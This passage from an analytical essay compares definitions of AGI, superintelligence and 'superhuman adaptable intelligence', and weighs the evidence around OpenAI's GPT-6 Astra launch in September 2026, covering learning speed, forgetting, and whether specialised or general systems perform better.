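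| Forgetful learner | Can learn, then forgets | Can learn, then forgets | Can learn, then forgets | Can learn, then forgets |

The apprentice and the forgetful learner cannot do any of the tasks yet. The four readings give these verdicts:

| | Everything now | One learner | A system for each | Most tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office system | No | No | No | Yes |
| Apprentice | No | Yes | Yes | No |
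| Forgetful learner | No | No | Yes | No |

The forgetful learner passes "a system for each" because its owner can make four copies and train each on a different task.

A system that already beat people at all four tasks would satisfy every reading. But if a fifth task became important and the system couldn't learn it, the system would satisfy only the "most tasks" reading. This is a good reason to include learning in the definition, as Goldfeder and colleagues do.

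Their paper supports two of the readings. The abstract describes an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans, which sounds like one learner. Elsewhere the paper recommends building "the strongest available specialists" and combining them where necessary, which sounds more like a separate system for each task. The data scientist Eric Siegel favors the second reading, writing in Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that SAI means "tackling one task at a time".

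The requirement of "a system for each" task is too easy to satisfy unless it limits how much people can help. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent years designing AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. If that counts as adaptation, the researchers did most of the adapting, and SAI describes a successful research field more than a machine. To describe a machine, the definition has to state how much new design work engineers may do for each task.

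### Good, Bostrom and OpenAI

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, described an "ultraintelligent machine" in a 1965 article. It would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His definition, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and OpenAI's definition of AGI differ from SAI in several ways:

| | Which tasks? | How much better? | Now or after learning? | One system or several? |
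|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | Far better than the cleverest person | Now | One |
| Bostrom | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better than humans | Now | Either |
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Now | Unclear |
| SAI, formal definition | All human tasks, and useful ones beyond them | Better than humans | After learning | Unclear |

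Good's definition is a strict version of "everything now", limited to mental work. Bostrom's is slightly looser, because "virtually all" allows a few weaknesses. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he also allows for a collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds work together so well that the group far outperforms any existing one. A well-organised team of specialists could therefore qualify. OpenAI's definition is a version of "most tasks", so the office system might meet it, depending on how much of the economy consists of work like helping patients.

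Unlike Good's machine, SAI doesn't have to be far better than people, and it can start out unable to do a task. But it also has to learn physical tasks, which Good left out.

SAI might lead to superintelligence, even though it can sound like a more modest goal. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". AI research is an important human task by almost any standard, so an SAI system would have to be able to learn to do it better than people. Even if SAI only means a system for each task, one of those systems would be a superhuman AI researcher.

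Goldfeder and colleagues hope clearer terms will calm the argument between people who expect AI to bring disaster and people who expect a near-utopia. Changing the goal from AGI to SAI doesn't remove this reason for either expectation.

### Adaptation speed

Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new tasks. To compare two systems, testers have to decide what each system knows at the start, what resources it can use, how well it has to perform the new task, and whether it has to keep its old skills.

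Starting knowledge matters because a Portuguese speaker will usually learn Spanish faster than a Japanese speaker will, without being any better at learning languages. Chollet's measure of intelligence discounts what a system already knew, while adaptation speed rewards that knowledge, since a system that can already do the task needs no time to learn it.

Goldfeder and colleagues might accept a test that rewards prior knowledge, since they want systems to acquire general knowledge first through self-supervised learning. In this method, a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as a missing word in a sentence. An employer may not care why a system learns quickly either. But such a test partly measures what the system can already do, which Goldfeder and colleagues wanted to avoid.

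The budget could be time, money, energy or practice. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months by running many copies of the game at once. It learned in fewer months than most professional players, but needed far more games. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer actions than people but at a much higher cost. Goldfeder and colleagues write that learning should be quick and efficient under "realistic resource constraints", but they don't say which resources to count.

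The target level can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 80% after a day of practice but never gets above 85%. Another takes a week to reach 80% and a month to reach 95%. The first reaches 80% seven times as fast, but if the best people score 90%, only the second exceeds them.

Forgetting is a problem for neural networks. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to single-digit numbers and then trained it to add two. The network lost the ability to add one as it learned to add two. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

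Suppose a fast learner learns any task in one day but forgets it when learning another, while a slow learner takes five days per task and forgets nothing. An accountancy firm wants help with tax returns, translation and timetables.

| What the firm needs | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Each task once | 3 days of learning | 15 days of learning |
| All three tasks in turn, 20 times | 60 days of learning | 15 days of learning |
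| One copy with all three skills at once | Never | 15 days of learning |
| Three copies with one skill each | Ready after 1 day | Ready after 5 days |

The fast learner wins if the firm needs each task only once. If the tasks keep coming back in turn, the fast learner has to relearn them each round, so after n rounds it has spent 3n days learning. The slow learner spends 15 days in total, however many rounds there are. The two are level after five rounds, and the slow learner is ahead from the sixth.

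Copying the software puts the fast learner ahead again, unless a job needs several skills at once. For example, a copy that knows only tax law and another that knows only German may struggle to explain a German tax return.

A system can also make up for a poor memory by taking notes. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that models have gone "unreasonably far" with a scratchpad. OpenAI's staff had also written instructions to teach earlier models how the company works, but he says many of these now make Astra perform worse. So keeping every old lesson isn't always an advantage. A test of forgetting should check whether the system can still do the old task well, whatever method it uses.

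### Does SAI meet its own criteria?

Goldfeder and colleagues reject other definitions as infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess. Their own definition has problems with feasibility, consistency and assessment too, though some of these problems are easy to fix.

The case for SAI being feasible is that a system only has to be able to learn tasks, so it need not spread its resources over all of them at once. But no system can exceed people at a task they already do perfectly. Anyone who learns noughts and crosses properly will never lose, so the best a machine can do against them is draw. Taken literally, the formal definition therefore makes SAI impossible. The abstract's wording excludes this example, since noughts and crosses is not important, but people also do some important things perfectly, such as checking that a patient's name matches the name on a wristband. The definition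 should require a system to match people where they cannot be beaten, or to do the task faster or more cheaply.

Whether SAI is consistent is harder to judge. It is not presented as general, so it cannot contradict a claim to be general. But many people would call a single system that could learn any human task generally intelligent. Hassabis, for example, says he uses the term to mean general learning. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* raised the same objection to LeCun's earlier statement that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence "in all domains where humans are intelligent", replying that this would meet most people's definition of AGI.

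Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's, but they object to calling it general. On the "one learner" reading, much of the difference between SAI and AGI is in the name, although SAI also has to exceed people and learn useful tasks that they can't do. The difference is substantive on the "system for each" reading, because a collection of narrow specialists is not one general intelligence. That reading also fits the paper's title better, since the title is a call for AI researchers to embrace specialisation.

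The word "exceed" also keeps human performance as a threshold. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that systems can surpass people without imitating them, for example by playing against themselves. This is a good answer to the worry that human scores will influence how researchers build AI, but AlphaZero's developers still needed to know how strong the best players were to call it superhuman.

Siegel objects to the word "superhuman" for a different reason. He thinks it keeps some of the hype around AGI and helps companies raise money, and he notes that LeCun's new start-up had just raised $1 billion. He still calls the paper "a net positive", mainly for its emphasis on adaptability.

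SAI is weakest on testability, the criterion Goldfeder and colleagues use against OpenAI's definition. They say nobody can assess OpenAI's definition because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks. But SAI's formal definition covers every human task, a longer list than the "most economically valuable work" that OpenAI's covers. Measuring the speed of learning doesn't shorten the list, because a system that learns chess in an hour may never learn to calm a frightened child.

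They would probably answer that testers can try a sample of new tasks. If a system learned 100 tasks chosen at random from a list, testers could be about 95% confident that it could learn at least 97% of the list, since a system that could learn only 97% would learn all 100 less than 5% of the time (0.97^100 is about 0.048). This would be impressive, but it wouldn't show that the system could learn every task. And if sampling is an acceptable way to test for SAI, OpenAI can use it too.

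Somebody also has to write the list, which is difficult while utility remains undefined. Angelo Varlotta makes this point in *Intelligence Is Not General. It Never Was* (2026), an otherwise favourable essay about the paper. He writes that shifting the problem from generality to utility does not solve it.

Testers could check, for example, the claim that within 30 days and for less than $100,000, a system can learn to do any job on a published list better than the median professional, without engineers redesigning it, and still do the jobs it learned before. The numbers in this claim are arbitrary, and changing one could change the verdict, but everyone would know what the verdict meant.

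### Do specialists win?

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to beat general ones, and say that the AI that predicts protein structures should not also do our laundry. They compare this to evolution and business, where an animal or company that tries to do everything tends to lose to one better suited to its environment. Their main example in AI is AlphaFold, whose designers chose its architecture and training data for one scientific problem.

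They also cite negative transfer, which happens when learning one task makes a system worse at another. During training, a network's settings are adjusted in response to each mistake. Practice at one task helps with another if both require similar adjustments, but the tasks interfere with each other if they require opposite adjustments or the network is too small for both.

Robotics offers evidence on both sides. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project combined data from 22 kinds of robot. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, RT-1-X, a model trained on the combined data, did about 50% better on average than the laboratory's own method. It did no better than the same kind of model trained only on a laboratory's own robot when that laboratory had plenty of data. But RT-2-X, a much larger model also trained on the combined data, did better than both, so a small model's failure to benefit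 from shared training doesn't show that specialists will always do better.

AlphaFold's history also suggests that a broader system can outperform narrower ones. AlphaFold 2 worked on proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its developers reported that it predicted how drugs attach to proteins much better than leading tools made only for that purpose. AlphaFold 3 is still specialized compared with a chatbot.

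In mathematics, general models have overtaken several specialised ones. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, together scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and one solution took three days. In 2025, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each scored 35, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. The problems differed between the two years, and DeepMind had given Gemini extra training in mathematics, so the scores are not a clean comparison of general and specialised models.

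OpenAI prepared a version of its o1 model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, by giving it extra training and hand-written strategies for choosing which answers to submit. It scored 213 points. The company's next general model, o3, scored about 396 on the same problems without those strategies, enough for a gold medal.

General models have since contributed to research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. The previous limit was 240, and before that it had been 246 for more than a decade. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, also a general model.

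General models' progress in biology and chemistry looks slower. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

These tests don't include specialised systems, so they can't show whether one would do better. Percentages on different tests are also not directly comparable. In hurricane forecasting, the most accurate model of a storm's track is a specialised system from DeepMind, and biologists still use AlphaFold and similar programs for protein structures. One likely reason for the difference is that general models learn from enormous amounts of text, which includes mathematics and computer code, while much of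 what a system needs to know about storms and proteins is in other kinds of data.

Most of these comparisons are also between an older specialist and a newer generalist. Goldfeder and colleagues claim only that, given equal resources, a system will do better at one task if it doesn't have to devote any of them to others. To test this, researchers would have to take the latest general model, specialise one copy for a single task, use the same resources to improve another copy in general, and compare the two on that task. The specialised copy might well win, but o1's example suggests that the next general model could overtake it within months.

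The claim is also hard to refute as stated, because they say a generalist will not match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different tasks to different parts of the network. Many large language models do something like this, passing each piece of text to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. If any successful generalist counts as a group of specialists, no result could refute the claim. The name "expert" is also misleading, since the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024 and found no obvious tendency for particular experts to handle particular subjects, such as biology or philosophy.

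In a blog post about the paper, Natnael Getahun (2026) disputes the comparison with evolution because an animal can't easily change its environment or its body, while engineers can give an AI system more computing power or a new architecture. He sees no problem with one AI that folds both proteins and laundry if it's "cheap and really good at both tasks." He would prefer researchers to reduce negative transfer instead of giving up on general systems, since building a separate system for every need would take a long time.

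OpenAI has chosen that approach. Brockman told Stratechery that the company wants to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack" for people's work and personal lives. The two strategies can also be combined. A general model that can operate scientific software can run AlphaFold when it needs a protein's shape, and its prediction will be exactly as good as AlphaFold's. Goldfeder and colleagues also suggest combining specialists into larger systems, but they want engineers to design how the parts work together, which a general model can increasingly do itself.

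### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was less definite in the Stratechery interview before the launch, where he said the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it or the next one.

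Three days later, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia made the chips OpenAI used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang therefore has a financial reason to make the claim, though that doesn't make it false.

Huang's post did not define AGI. Roytburg (2026) recalls in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that in March Huang had described it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. An analyst told her that whether Astra could do this was "a hypothetical" until someone used it to build such a company. Even a system that could build a very successful software company might be unable to help a patient out of bed.

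According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed as a test. The two would count success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include learning a new video game within hours, which many people can do, and writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, which very few can. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

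Brockman told Stratechery that the real question was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to their needs, which is close to the "one learner" reading and to SAI. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) compares his AGI claim with the definition in OpenAI's charter, and points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. On Artificial Analysis's version of that test, Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor.

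On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra's results against many tests that researchers had proposed. Astra itself had no results for some of these tests. The comparison relied instead on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain.

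The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI had just announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which a more capable internal model had found and Astra had only helped to formalise and check. The proof is therefore evidence that some AI system can do such work, which is all that "a system for each" requires, but not that Astra can.

The main pieces of evidence bear on different readings:

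| Evidence | Reading it bears on | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Astra learned new games in fewer actions than people | One learner | It learns one kind of task very efficiently |
| Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Everything now, most tasks | It is excellent at one important kind of task |
| Astra matched or beat freelancers on 20.8% of Remote Labor Index projects | Everything now, most tasks | It is not yet better than people at most work of this kind |
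| A stronger OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof | A system for each | Some AI system can do this work |
| DeepMind's specialised model leads in forecasting hurricane tracks | A system for each | Specialists can exceed people where general models have not |

This mix of brilliance and failure fits the "strange intelligence" that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected. The failures rule out "everything now" for Astra, and whether it meets "most tasks" depends heavily on which test of economic value one trusts.

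"A system for each" has the most support, partly because it can draw on every AI system. Even among general models, the best one depends on the task. In OpenAI's own tables, Astra beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6% to 87.8%) but loses on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects (57.2% to 65.0%). There is still much less evidence for physical work such as nursing.

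The games are the best evidence that Astra is "one learner", but they are a narrow sample of what people learn. The AI researcher Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI", namely how well a system reasons about new problems and adapts to them. A stronger test, which the benchmarks in OpenAI's launch tables don't include, would have Astra learn a series of real jobs and then return to the first.

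Financial markets offer indirect evidence about the economic readings. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise, as a rule of thumb by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Astra's release barely moved real rates. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT had found that long-term yields on US government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Investors may be wrong, though, and they are betting on how widely businesses will use AI as well as on what it can do. A system could be able to do most economically valuable work for years before most employers used it.
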